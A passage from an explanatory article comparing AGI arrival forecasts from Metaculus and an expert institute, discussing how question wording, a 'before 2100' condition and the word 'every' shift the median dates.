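| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The earliest and latest dates come from different people answering differently worded questions. Two comparisons suggest that the wording matters a lot. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably answered both questions, the harder conditions moved the date by about four years. At the institute, where experts and superforecasters answered the same question, the dates were only three years apart. The remaining gap of about 15 years between the two organisations could come from either the forecasters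 or the definitions, and separating these would require giving both groups the same question.

The condition "if before 2100" makes the institute's dates earlier than they would be without it. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and AGI would become more likely than not sometime after 2050. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

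The forecasts could also be too cautious. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to The Decoder, DeepMind's Shane Legg, who devised the universal measure with Hutter, thinks "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. His view does not contradict a forecast of 2050 for a system that beats nearly all professionals at everything, because that is a higher standard.

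The word "every" probably pushes the institute's date back the most, because it ties the date to the occupation where AI improves most slowly. Suppose AI overtakes the best accountants and translators in 2030 but doesn't overtake the best diplomats until 2050. The experts' median would then be exactly right, but an accountant who used it to plan her career would have expected AI to overtake the best accountants 20 years later than it did.
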